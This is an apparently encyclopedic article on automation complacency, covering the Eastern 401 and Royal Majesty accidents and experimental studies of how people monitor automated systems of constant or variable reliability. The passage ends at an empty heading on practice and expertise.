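# Automation complacency and the complacency-potential rating scale

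## How complacency became a question for experiments

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than one should. Researchers usually infer it from a missed or late response when the automation fails. The idea comes from aviation, where accident investigators and safety staff used the word "complacency" for years before anyone measured it. In the early 1990s Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, psychologists at the Catholic University of America, began to measure it in a simulated cockpit. They also wrote a questionnaire, the complacency-potential rating scale (CPRS), meant to identify the people most prone to it.

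The problem arises because automation changes an operator's job. A pilot flying by hand reads the altimeter to decide how to move the controls next. Once an autopilot holds the altitude, the pilot reads the same dial only to catch faults, which almost never occur with good equipment. As automation becomes more reliable, an operator gains less from each check. Air traffic control faced a similar change in the 1980s, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned computer aids that would spot possible conflicts between aircraft. Controllers would do less controlling and more monitoring, but the planners warned that the aids would not catch everything and that controllers had to stay alert for the rest.

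### What psychologists knew about keeping watch

Psychologists had been studying how people watch for rare events since the 1940s. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed echoes, and Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. People watched a pointer move around a plain dial, one step a second, for two hours. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They caught noticeably fewer of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement.

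In such a task, a person who reports a signal that is there scores a hit, and one who fails to report it scores a miss. Reporting a signal that is not there is a false alarm. Hits alone can mislead, since someone who pressed the key every second would never miss. False alarms also help show whether a person with a falling hit rate has stopped seeing the signals or has grown reluctant to report doubtful ones.

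Studies of automation mostly count hits and report them as the detection rate, which is the share of automation failures that the person notices and answers correctly in the time allowed. An automation failure here is a malfunction that the automation should have caught but missed, leaving the person to catch it. Mackworth's watchers had no automated aid. A tired person will miss signals with or without an aid, so evidence of complacency has to come from a comparison, for example between people who have an aid and people who do the same job without one.

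### Two accidents

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 from New York, broke off its landing at Miami because the green light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down had not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and began working on the light. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what followed in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973). About five minutes before the crash, as the captain told the second officer to go below and look at the wheel, the flight recorder registered a slight downward jolt. The captain may have leaned on the control column while turning to speak. A push of 15 or 20 pounds was enough to release the altitude hold, leaving the autopilot in a mode that kept the aircraft's attitude steady but did not hold its height.

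Then one or both pilots eased back the throttles, and the aircraft began to sink. A half-second chime sounded when it was 250 feet off the selected altitude, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. A controller who saw 900 feet on the radar display asked how things were coming along, got a routine answer and assumed the equipment had given a false reading, as it sometimes did. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later of their injuries. The landing-gear light had not come on because both its bulbs had burned out.

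The NTSB said the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, while they were occupied with the landing gear. More generally, it observed that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable, and that they supervise the flight less closely when something more pressing needs their attention. Psychologists tested a similar hypothesis twenty years later. Flight 401 is not a clear case of automation failure, though, because the autopilot did what it was designed to do in that mode. The pilots did not know how light a push would change the aircraft's path, and Eastern's procedures had kept them from practising in that mode.

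The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in June 1995 took far longer to unfold. The ship left Bermuda for Boston under an autopilot that steered by GPS. Within about an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps and displayed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to recognise the receiver's signal that the data were invalid, so it kept steering by them.

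According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the officers checked their position every hour by plotting a fix on the chart, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. They also trusted an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning too, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, and they agreed almost perfectly. Loran-C, a separate radio-navigation system on board, could have revealed the error.

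Near the American coast, the chief officer assumed a radar echo was the buoy he was expecting, without seeing the buoy. On the next watch, the second officer never found the following buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and then blue and white water dead ahead. On the night of 10 June, the ship ran onto a shoal about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard were hurt. According to the NTSB, the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours.

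The NTSB put the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause. It also listed the company's poor training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him. Its investigators thought that, after three and a half years of good service from the system, the officers might have come to believe they no longer needed to compare two independent sources. By then the investigators had research to draw on, and they referred to a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as well as Flight 401. They also cited a 1980 warning by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry that people may start to use a backup alarm as their main check and stop looking at the instrument it backs up.

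Accidents like these make complacency plausible but cannot establish it. Investigators see the crews who relied on a system that failed, but rarely the many who relied on one just as much without incident. They also cannot easily separate reliance from distraction. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a research review by Gawron (2019), describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 reported aviation incidents. Failure to monitor was the largest group of errors, and its most frequent reason was distraction by another task, which Jones and Endsley counted separately from over-reliance on automation. The two are hard to separate on Flight 401 because the crew used the autopilot to free themselves to work on the light.

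### Two definitions that nobody could test

The first formal definition of complacency came out of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which was set up to catch problems before they caused accidents. From April 1976, pilots, controllers and others could send it confidential reports. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months and already listed automation among the subjects that needed study. One report described a five-minute failure of radar processing at the Miami air traffic control centre. The warning meant to alert controllers to a frozen display also failed, and the screens looked normal throughout.

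Analysts sorted such reports into categories, one of which was complacency. The 1976 ASRS coding manual described it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", as quoted by Gawron. Five years later, Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, asked in the title of a conference paper whether the term was useful for air safety. He defined complacency as a psychological state marked by a low index of suspicion.

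Both definitions describe something recognisable, but neither specifies what an experimenter should measure. The ASRS definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a belief (that the system is in order) and a lapse in behaviour (non-vigilance), and the word "may" leaves open whether the lapse has to happen. It also requires the belief to be unjustified but gives no standard for judging that. For example, an officer who has seen a GPS receiver work for three and a half years has good grounds for expecting it to work tonight. Wiener's definition covers only a state of mind, and "low" has no meaning without a standard for how much suspicion is appropriate.

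An analyst could often recognise complacency only by its result. If a crew missed a warning, the analyst inferred that they had been complacent, then used their complacency to explain why they missed it. Some people in aviation still object to the term on these grounds. *Complacency*, an entry in SKYbrary's online flight safety reference, reports the critics' view that the word replaces one large term with another and gives an illusion of understanding. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers needed to plant failures themselves, measure a response they could time, and include a comparison group.

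### An early test, and a null result

Thackray and Touchstone, two researchers at the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute in Oklahoma City, set out to study complacency experimentally. They presented their radar study *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task* (1982) as an exploration of the subject. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989) was a sharper test, in which 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a small block of text gave each aircraft's identity, altitude and speed.

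The students looked for two kinds of event. In the easy kind, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. In the hard kind, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which a person could discover only by comparing the numbers. Half the students had to find these pairs unaided. The other half had a computer aid that announced them, but they had been told in their instructions that it would probably miss a few and that they were its backup. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs that appeared during the session, one about 15 minutes in and the other near the end. Each event stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. The unaided students saw the same events at the same times, so the two groups could be compared, which accident reports don't allow.

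Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to be slower and to miss more, and expected the gap to widen as the session went on.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to detect the first event the aid missed | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Mean time to detect the second event the aid missed | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |
| Events detected, out of 40 | 35 | 36 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The aided students took twice as long to respond to the first failure, and their times varied widely, some being very slow. By the second failure the groups were equally fast, and over the whole session they detected almost the same number. Ratings of effort and attentiveness did not differ either. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that complacency might not be a significant problem over fairly short periods of monitoring, and they called for longer and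 more realistic studies.

The figures support a more cautious reading, because the gap closed mainly through the unaided students slowing down, from 14.1 to 23.9 seconds, while the aided students hardly changed. Across all the altitude pairs, the unaided group's average detection time rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second, broadly as vigilance research would predict. Fatigue in the unaided group may therefore have hidden a disadvantage of the aid. The sample was also small. With 40 chances to detect a failure in each group, chance could easily have hidden a real difference of ten percentage points. Two failures in two hours is also a high rate compared with the years of good service that the Royal Majesty's officers had experienced.

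Thackray and Touchstone suspected that motivation explained their result. Their students took the work seriously, and the instructions had told them that catching the aid's misses was an important part of the job. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suspected that the result came from the task, because people with only one screen to watch have no reason to look away, however much they trust the aid. The students had a further reason to keep looking, since the Xs appeared where the altitudes were displayed. The crew of Flight 401, by contrast, had a jammed light to repair. If complacency is a way of dividing attention, it should appear when other work competes for that attention, and in 1993 the three researchers found that people missed many failures when they had two other tasks to do by hand.

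The same reasoning led them to split the old concept in two. Complacency potential is a person's set of attitudes to automation, such as trust in it and confidence in its reliability, that may lead to poor checking under conditions such as heavy workload. Complacent behaviour is the poor checking itself. Someone with high complacency potential may still check well on a quiet watch with a single screen, and a wary person may miss a failure when there is too much else to do. A questionnaire can measure the attitudes, but only a task with planted failures can reveal the behaviour, so whether one predicts the other has to be tested. A related term, automation bias, means using an automated cue or recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The Royal Majesty's second officer did this when he reported a buoy he had not seen because the GPS showed the ship on track.

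## The 1993 experiment on constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had people do two tasks by hand while a computer handled a third and sometimes failed at it. Thackray and Touchstone's students, by contrast, only had to watch one screen. The 1993 experiment also compared constant reliability, where the computer caught the same share of malfunctions in every ten-minute period, with variable reliability, where that share alternated between high and low.

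The team first described this work in a report for the US Navy, which wanted to know what happens when a cockpit computer takes over tasks from a pilot and hands them back as the workload changes. The second part of *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gave results for 24 adults aged 19 to 43. The 1993 paper covers two experiments with 40 people in total, probably including the original 24. In one experiment, the participants' only job was to watch the automated task.

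### Three tasks on one screen

The participants worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that imitates several tasks a flight crew does at once. Its four tasks are keeping an aircraft on course, watching engine gauges, managing fuel and answering radio calls from air traffic control. Comstock and Arnegard (1992) presented the battery as a standard set of tasks for laboratory studies in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*. The battery ran on a desktop computer, and people who had never flown could use it. Researchers still use it, and Vogl et al. (2024) describe a US Army version.

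Parasuraman's group rewrote much of the software. In the first part of *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992) explained that they wanted tasks that resembled flying but also had counterparts in laboratory psychology. They tried to balance realism with experimental control, but leaned towards control. In their version, an experimenter could automate any task except the radio calls, and could script when the automation would fail on the gauges and the fuel. This let the team time each response to a failure. They left the radio calls out of the complacency experiment.

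In the tracking task, a green circle stood for the aircraft, and the participant used a joystick to hold it in the centre of a window. Without correction, the circle drifted towards the edge. The joystick controlled the circle's speed rather than its position, so the participant had to ease off before the circle overshot the centre. The drift was the sum of several slow waves, the fastest of which took about 16 seconds per cycle. The team had tested slower and faster versions on 12 volunteers and chose one of medium difficulty.

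Fuel management needed more planning. The window showed six tanks and eight pumps. The two main tanks each lost 800 gallons a minute, and the participant had to keep both close to 2,500 gallons by switching pumps on and off from the keyboard. Without refilling, a main tank would run dry in just over three minutes. Each pump moved fuel in one direction only, at a fixed rate between 400 and 800 gallons a minute. Occasionally a pump stopped working for a minute, and the participant had to find another route for the fuel.

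The automation monitored the engine gauges. Four vertical scales showed the temperature and pressure of two engines, and each pointer normally wobbled around the middle of its scale. In a malfunction, one pointer wobbled around a point above or below the middle. If the automation caught the malfunction, a red warning light came on above the gauges, the participant's response keys stopped working, and the computer corrected the pointer in four seconds. If the automation missed it, the red light stayed off and the green "OK" light stayed on, as in normal operation. The participant had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge.

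A correct press immediately returned the pointer to the centre, where it stayed still for a second and a half. If the participant did not press the key within ten seconds, the program reset the gauge anyway. The display gave no other sign of the miss, so a participant who was looking elsewhere would not have known about the failure. Someone who seldom looked at the gauges would see few failures and could easily conclude that the gauges needed little monitoring.

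### How the program scored each task

The program recorded every press of the monitoring keys and timed responses to a tenth of a second. The experimenters could calculate the detection rate, average reaction time and false alarm rate from these records. The program also logged presses of the wrong key, which were rare.

For tracking, the score was the root mean square error, a kind of average distance from the target that gives extra weight to large deviations. The software took a reading ten times a second and calculated

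RMS error = √[ Σ(xᵢ² + (K·yᵢ)²) / N ]

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the circle's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre in reading i, N is the number of readings, and K corrects for the screen's different resolution in the two directions. The fuel score used the same kind of average for the distance of the two main tanks from 2,500 gallons. With these two scores, the team could check whether people who caught more failures had paid for it on the manual tasks.

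The timed key presses improved on a cruder measure that the team had used in another experiment in the same Navy report. In that experiment, the computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally did it slightly oddly, for example by letting the tracking circle drift. When the experimenters asked afterwards what people had noticed, they reported 50% of the oddities in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. These figures depend on what people remembered as well as what they saw. The participants also had little reason to look for the oddities, since they could do nothing about them.

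### Instructions and schedule

Each participant first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters asked participants to give each task equal attention and afterwards told them how well they had done. They then said that the computer would take over the gauges, so participants should concentrate on tracking and fuel. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and deal with any malfunction it missed.

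Thackray and Touchstone had stressed to their students the importance of backing up the computer. The instructions here made the gauges secondary to the manual tasks, just as an autopilot is secondary for a pilot who has switched it on to do something else. The experimenters had more or less asked for some neglect of the gauges, and a different emphasis might well have raised everyone's detection rate. But the wording cannot explain a difference between the groups, because all the participants heard the same instructions.

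The main part of the experiment lasted two hours, divided into four sessions of three ten-minute blocks. Each block had 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments, four on each gauge. The pointer moved up in half of them and down in the other half. The automation detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) at the high level of reliability and nine (56.25%) at the low level, leaving the person to detect the rest.

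In the constant-reliability group, half the people had the high level throughout and half had the low level. In the variable-reliability group, the level switched at the end of each block, with half the people starting high and half starting low. Over the first ten blocks, a person with constant high reliability faced 20 automation failures and a person with constant low reliability faced 70. Everyone in the variable group faced 45, the same as the constant group's average. For the last two blocks, the experimenters shut the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown, so people had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves.

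Both levels of reliability are far below what an airline would accept in a cockpit, but an experimenter with only two hours per participant needs frequent failures to measure a detection rate. Even so, scores at the high level were coarse, because a participant given two failures in a block could score only 0, 50 or 100%.

### Why consistency might matter

The comparison between constant and variable reliability came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which she described in her book *Mindfulness* (1989). A person forms an impression of something on first encountering it, when there is no reason to think hard about it. When the same thing reappears in the same form, the impression returns, and most people do not reconsider it even if it has begun to matter. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel,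 2002) quotes Langer's remark that such an impression "settles unobtrusively into our minds". Langer thought that routine, repetition and extremes of workload encouraged premature commitment, and Parasuraman's group pointed out that a pilot can encounter all of these in an automated cockpit.

Suppose a participant sees the red light come on several times in the first few minutes, and the computer corrects the pointer each time. The participant decides that the automation can cope and turns to the fuel task. If the automation continues to perform in the same way, the participant has no reason to reconsider. If its performance changes every ten minutes, the first impression soon becomes inaccurate, and the participant has reason to keep checking. The team therefore predicted that the two groups would catch similar numbers of failures at first, but that the variable group would gradually come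 to catch more.

A simpler theory is that people match their checking to how often the automation fails. In that case, people with constant low reliability should do much better than people with constant high reliability, because they see three and a half times as many failures. Langer's idea is mainly about consistency, so people could form a fixed opinion of mediocre automation just as they could of good automation. The experiment could help separate the two theories because its constant group included both reliability levels.

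### What people caught and missed

In the 1993 paper, people using automation with constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, and people using automation with variable reliability detected 82%. Parasuraman and colleagues found a substantial gap after about 20 minutes of work with the automation. In the Navy report's block-by-block results, the groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in each of the next 11. After the fourth block, the variable group was detecting more than 80% of failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low.

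Reliability did not change until the end of the first block, so until then the constant and variable groups were doing the same thing, with half of each on high reliability and half on low. Any gap between them in that block had to come from chance or from who happened to be in which group. According to the Navy report, the variable group's advantage was present early, so a little of the later gap may have had the same origin, though that would not explain why the gap grew.

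When the experimenters shut off the automation, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group. Both groups now had the same task, with 16 malfunctions in each block, and differed only in whether the automation's reliability had been constant or variable during the previous 100 minutes. Both had detected malfunctions well in practice, when they did all three tasks by hand, so the constant group did not lack the ability. Its members may have been slow to realise that the automation had stopped helping, or may have lost the habit of looking, but the detection rates don't show which.

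People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, whether the reliability was constant or variable, so the faults were evidently easy to see for anyone who looked. This also supports the team's explanation of Thackray and Touchstone's null result, which is that the students had only one task. Prinzel adds that the earlier sessions were short, but that does not fit the evidence, because those sessions lasted two hours and a gap appeared in about 20 minutes in the new experiment.

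The contrast between one task and three is limited evidence of complacency, because extra work makes people worse at monitoring even without automation. When Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy had eight people do the tasks by hand, first one at a time, then in pairs and then all together, performance on each task fell as others were added, especially on tracking and monitoring. Someone who misses failures while doing three tasks may be relying on the automation, or may just have too little attention for all three. The comparison between constant and variable reliability provides most of the evidence for complacency because both groups have the same workload.

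### Rival explanations

A group can have a higher detection rate for reasons unrelated to complacency, and Parasuraman and colleagues tried to rule out several of these in the Navy report. The first was a speed-accuracy trade-off, in which people get more answers right by taking longer over each. The variable group's reaction times were no different from the constant group's, so it had not gained accuracy by slowing down. This check covers only the failures that people caught, because missed failures have no reaction times.

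The number of failures might also have affected how well each group did, because people in vigilance tasks tend to catch a larger share of signals when signals are frequent. The constant group's results are evidence against this. Its members on low reliability had seven failures in every block, more than the variable group's average of four and a half, yet they did not do significantly better than those on high reliability, who had two. The team found this somewhat surprising. The result counts against the theory that people match their checking to the failure rate, but not decisively. The 24 participants were spread over four schedules, and an average of six people per schedule was few enough that a moderate effect of reliability could have gone unnoticed. Later experiments tested other levels of reliability.

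The variable group might also have caught more failures by neglecting the manual tasks. The team concluded that this had not happened, because they found no significant difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management. The result is a little puzzling, because if the variable group looked at the gauges more often, they must have looked at something else less often. Attention does seem to move between these tasks. In the Navy report's other experiment, people watched the gauges better while the computer did the tracking, although the benefit faded with practice.

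The extra glances may have done little harm to performance. A glance takes less than a second and the tracking circle moved slowly, so a person could fit in extra glances without letting it drift far. The fuel scores may also have been too noisy to show a small decline. In the other experiment, they varied so much from person to person that an apparent benefit of automation to fuel management did not reach significance. The scores alone cannot show where people were looking, so researchers later recorded eye movements.

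The Navy report does not include false-alarm rates for this experiment, although the program could record them, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from greater willingness to respond. That willingness is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because participants had four keys and a ten-second limit and could hardly have caught four failures in five by guessing.

The team's prediction from Langer's theory came true, but the detection rates do not show what people were thinking, and a simpler explanation would also fit. Seven failures in ten minutes, after a block with only two, are hard to overlook. The low-reliability blocks may have reminded people to look at the gauges, even if they had formed no early commitment that needed undoing. To decide between the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the reliability at different points in the session, or ask people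 during it what they thought of the automation.

The team described its results as the first empirical evidence of the performance consequences of complacency. They are better evidence than the accident reports. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman obtained the same pattern in 1997, and a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports complacency in experts as well as novices. Calling the constant-reliability group complacent still involves a judgement. Its members missed failures that other people caught under the same workload, which suggests that they checked less. Whether they checked too little depends on how important catching failures was relative to the tracking and fuel tasks, which the experimenters had not specified.

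### The person and the machine together

The detection rate covers only the malfunctions that the automation missed. For an aircraft's owner, it matters more how many malfunctions both the automation and the person miss. If the automation catches a share r of the malfunctions and the person catches a share d of the rest, together they catch r + (1 − r)d. The table applies this formula to a block of 16 malfunctions.

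| Condition | Caught by the automation | Left to the person | Caught by the person | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 | 0.7 | 14.7 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| Variable reliability, average block | 11.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 15.2 |

These totals are estimates that the team did not publish. They are calculated from the pooled detection rates, assuming that people caught 33% of the failures at both levels of constant reliability and 82% in both the good and the bad blocks of variable reliability. The true rates may have differed somewhat between levels.

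People with constant high reliability missed two out of every three failures, but the combined total for person and machine was only half a malfunction per block below the variable group's. People with constant low reliability supervised equally poorly, and their total was more than three malfunctions lower than the high-reliability group's. That difference came entirely from the machine, so the total is a misleading measure of how well people supervised.

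The same calculation gives about 14.7 for the variable group's low-reliability blocks, equal to the total for constant high reliability. An attentive person with poor automation thus does about as well as an inattentive person with good automation, so the total does not show how attentive the person was. The detection rate reflects attentiveness but not the quality of the automation. The variable group's 82% is far higher than 33%, although most of the extra work was catching faults that better automation would have dealt with.

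For the same reason, the results are weak support for making automation erratic to keep its supervisor alert. If the constant high-reliability automation had caught just one more malfunction in each block, 15 out of 16, and people had still caught a third of the rest, the total would have been 15.3, slightly above the variable group's. In normal running, a modest improvement in the automation can raise the total as much as a large improvement in human monitoring.

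A breakdown reverses this, because the total then depends entirely on the person's detection rate. At 33%, a person working alone would catch about five malfunctions in 16, and at 82% about 13. The real gap after the shutdown was smaller, because the constant group improved. But in the team's own combined scores for person and computer, the variable group's advantage was especially clear in those last two blocks. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been 99 to 100% reliable.

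The 1993 experiment did not test automation that catches 99% of malfunctions, but the formula shows why the danger of such a system would be hard to see in advance. A supervisor who catches a third of the remaining malfunctions would bring the total to 99.3%, and one who catches 82% of them would bring it to 99.8%. Telling these two supervisors apart would take a very long record of normal operation, and their employer would have little reason to try until the automation stopped working.

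## Which conditions make missed failures more or less likely

Even with the better automation, people in the 1993 experiment faced a failure every five minutes on average, while an airline pilot may fly for years without one. Later experiments made failures rarer, varied the quality of the automation, rearranged the screen, gave people more practice and made the failures harder to see. People fairly consistently miss more failures when failures are rare or when they have other tasks to do at the same time, but the evidence on the other conditions is thinner or more mixed.

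### One failure in half an hour

In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested conditions closer to the pilot's, with only one failure in each 30-minute session. Their 36 students worked in three groups. One did the three tasks of the 1993 experiment, another only monitored the gauges, and the third did a simple visual task. Each group's scores from manual practice serve as its baseline.

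| Task | Detection in manual practice | Detection of the single failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges, tracking and fuel | 83% | 58% |
| Gauges only | 100% | 88% |
| Simple visual task | 83% | 42% |

The first two rows agree with the 1993 result, since people with other work to do missed the failure far more often than people without it. The third row is more surprising, because more than half of these students missed the failure even though they had nothing to distract them. A dull display on which one thing happens in half an hour resembles Mackworth's clock, and detection was poorer late in the session in two of the three groups, which is consistent with the vigilance decrement. Having too little to do, as well as too much, can apparently cause a supervisor to miss a rare failure.

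Each group had only about 12 students, so the gap between 58% and 42% is about two students. The gap between 88% and 42% is more reliable. Practice is also an imperfect baseline because it came first, when the students were fresh.

A larger experiment, reported in *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), used more reliable automation. Its 73 participants supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Given the sample size, the true figure for the miss could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 45%, but even 45% is low. The older pattern therefore seems to hold for automation that is almost always right. But all 73 people worked with the automation, so it is unknown how many would have found the same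 target unaided.

Trust in the automation fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. Someone who misses a failure sees only a perfect record, and so has less reason to look carefully next time.

False alarms are easier to detect than misses because a false alarm gives the person something to judge, whereas a miss leaves the display looking normal. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports a similar gap among 96 people, who failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. The failures in the 1993 experiment were all misses, so its detection rates apply to the kind of failure that is harder to detect.

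### How reliable the automation is

Parasuraman and colleagues found in a 1993 experiment that the consistency of an automated system's reliability affected how often people missed its failures, but there was no significant difference between the two levels of constant reliability they tested. Many later papers cite the experiment as evidence that better automation makes people worse supervisors, which is a broader claim than the results support.

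Other experiments did find that the level of reliability matters. May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied reliability in 1993 and found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people working by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the original experiment in 2004, and their results also pointed to more complacency with highly reliable automation.

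Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009) give the clearest figures in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*. They tested 120 people aged 19 to 22 at Banaras Hindu University in India on the same three tasks, with automation that caught a constant 25%, 50% or 87.5% of malfunctions. The last column of the table shows the combined detection rate of the person and the machine, calculated with the formula r + (1 − r)d from the 1993 analysis.

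| Caught by the automation | Share of the rest caught by the person | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59% | 69% |
| 50% | 46% | 73% |
| 87.5% | 42% | 93% |

People caught significantly more failures when the automation was least reliable. Most of the decline came between 25% and 50% reliability, and detection fell only about three more points between 50% and 87.5%. This may explain the null result in 1993, because both reliability levels tested then were above 50%, where the differences are too small to detect with so few participants.

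The table also shows that much of the benefit of a more reliable machine can be lost when people catch fewer of its failures. When reliability rose from 25% to 50%, the combined total rose only from 69% to 73%. It would have reached about 80% if people had kept catching 59% of the failures, so about two-thirds of the possible gain was lost.

Participants had to catch at least 60% of malfunctions in manual practice to enter this experiment. Even with the worst automation, their average later fell just below 60%. This fits the finding of May and colleagues that people using poor automation still catch fewer malfunctions than they do manually, although tiredness may account for some of the drop.

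In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, 96 participants each watched three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Detection stayed mostly the same across the three, which seems to contradict the results above. The paper's explanation is that people tend to form one level of trust for a whole system. If so, the weakest display might lower trust in the other two. People may fail to distinguish good components from poor ones and still relax more when an entire system is good. All three levels were also in the upper range, where the 2009 figures changed little.

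*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments in which an aid either raised an alarm or stayed silent, and people could check its verdict against further information. People checked less often when the aid was more accurate. This decline looked steeper when the aid was silent than when it raised an alarm, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Checking less may be reasonable, because a more accurate aid needs less checking, but people will then catch a smaller share of the failures that remain.

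### Workload, and how much of the job the automation does

People generally miss more failures when they have more work. The 96 people with three displays did worse under high workload than under low workload, but such comparisons reveal little about what happens as one person's workload rises or falls. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tracked changes within each person. Their 204 students spent three half-hour sessions on simulated air traffic control, accepting aircraft into a sector and handing them off while automation helped with conflicts. The automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly. Every three minutes the simulation paused, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

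After students rated their workload or fatigue above their own usual level, they resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed. Each student was compared only with themselves, so the result cannot simply reflect less able students finding the work more demanding. Unexpectedly, students resolved more of the missed conflicts after their trust had risen above its usual level, although an earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses. Griffiths and colleagues accept that the findings on these states are inconsistent across experiments.

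Half the students had automation that resolved conflicts by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to decide whether they would conflict. When the automation failed, the students with highlighting responded faster. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues had already found this trade-off in other systems, where workload falls and routine performance improves as automation takes over more of the job, but people handle its failures less well. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

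Highlighting can also be the more dangerous kind of help. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people a similar simulation with a single failure. The table compares each group's miss rate with the rate for people whose automation only resolved conflicts.

| Help the automation gave | Part that failed | Miss rate against the comparison group |
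|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | (comparison group) |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

With reliable highlighting, people were 23.6 seconds faster than the comparison group to spot a conflict that the automation had failed to resolve. But when the highlighting failed, many people missed the conflict altogether. Bowden and colleagues infer that people had relied on the highlights to decide where to look, and so paid less attention to an unmarked pair of aircraft than they would have if nothing had ever been marked.

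The two experiments measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Highlighting improved speed in the first and increased misses in the second. It also failed six times in the first experiment but only once in the second, so students in the first may have learned to check the unmarked aircraft after seeing it miss a conflict.

### Where the gauges are on the screen

In the early experiments, the manual tasks were in the middle of the screen and the automated gauges were off to one side. People might have missed failures simply because the gauges were out of the way, in which case a designer could solve the problem by moving them.

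Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, put the gauges in the centre. Twelve nonpilots did the three tasks in four half-hour sessions over two days. For six, the automation stayed at the higher of the two 1993 reliability levels, and for the other six it alternated between the two. As before, people monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied. They showed no sign of trading speed for accuracy or neglecting one task for another. Singh and colleagues concluded that putting the gauges in the centre cannot prevent these monitoring failures.

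Their result is good evidence that gauge position was not the main cause of the original effect, because the gap between constant and variable reliability remained after the gauges were moved to the center. It is much weaker evidence that position makes no difference. All 12 participants had central gauges, so any comparison with side gauges relies on earlier experiments with other people. With only six people in each group, a modest benefit from central placement could easily have gone unnoticed.

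### Practice and expertise

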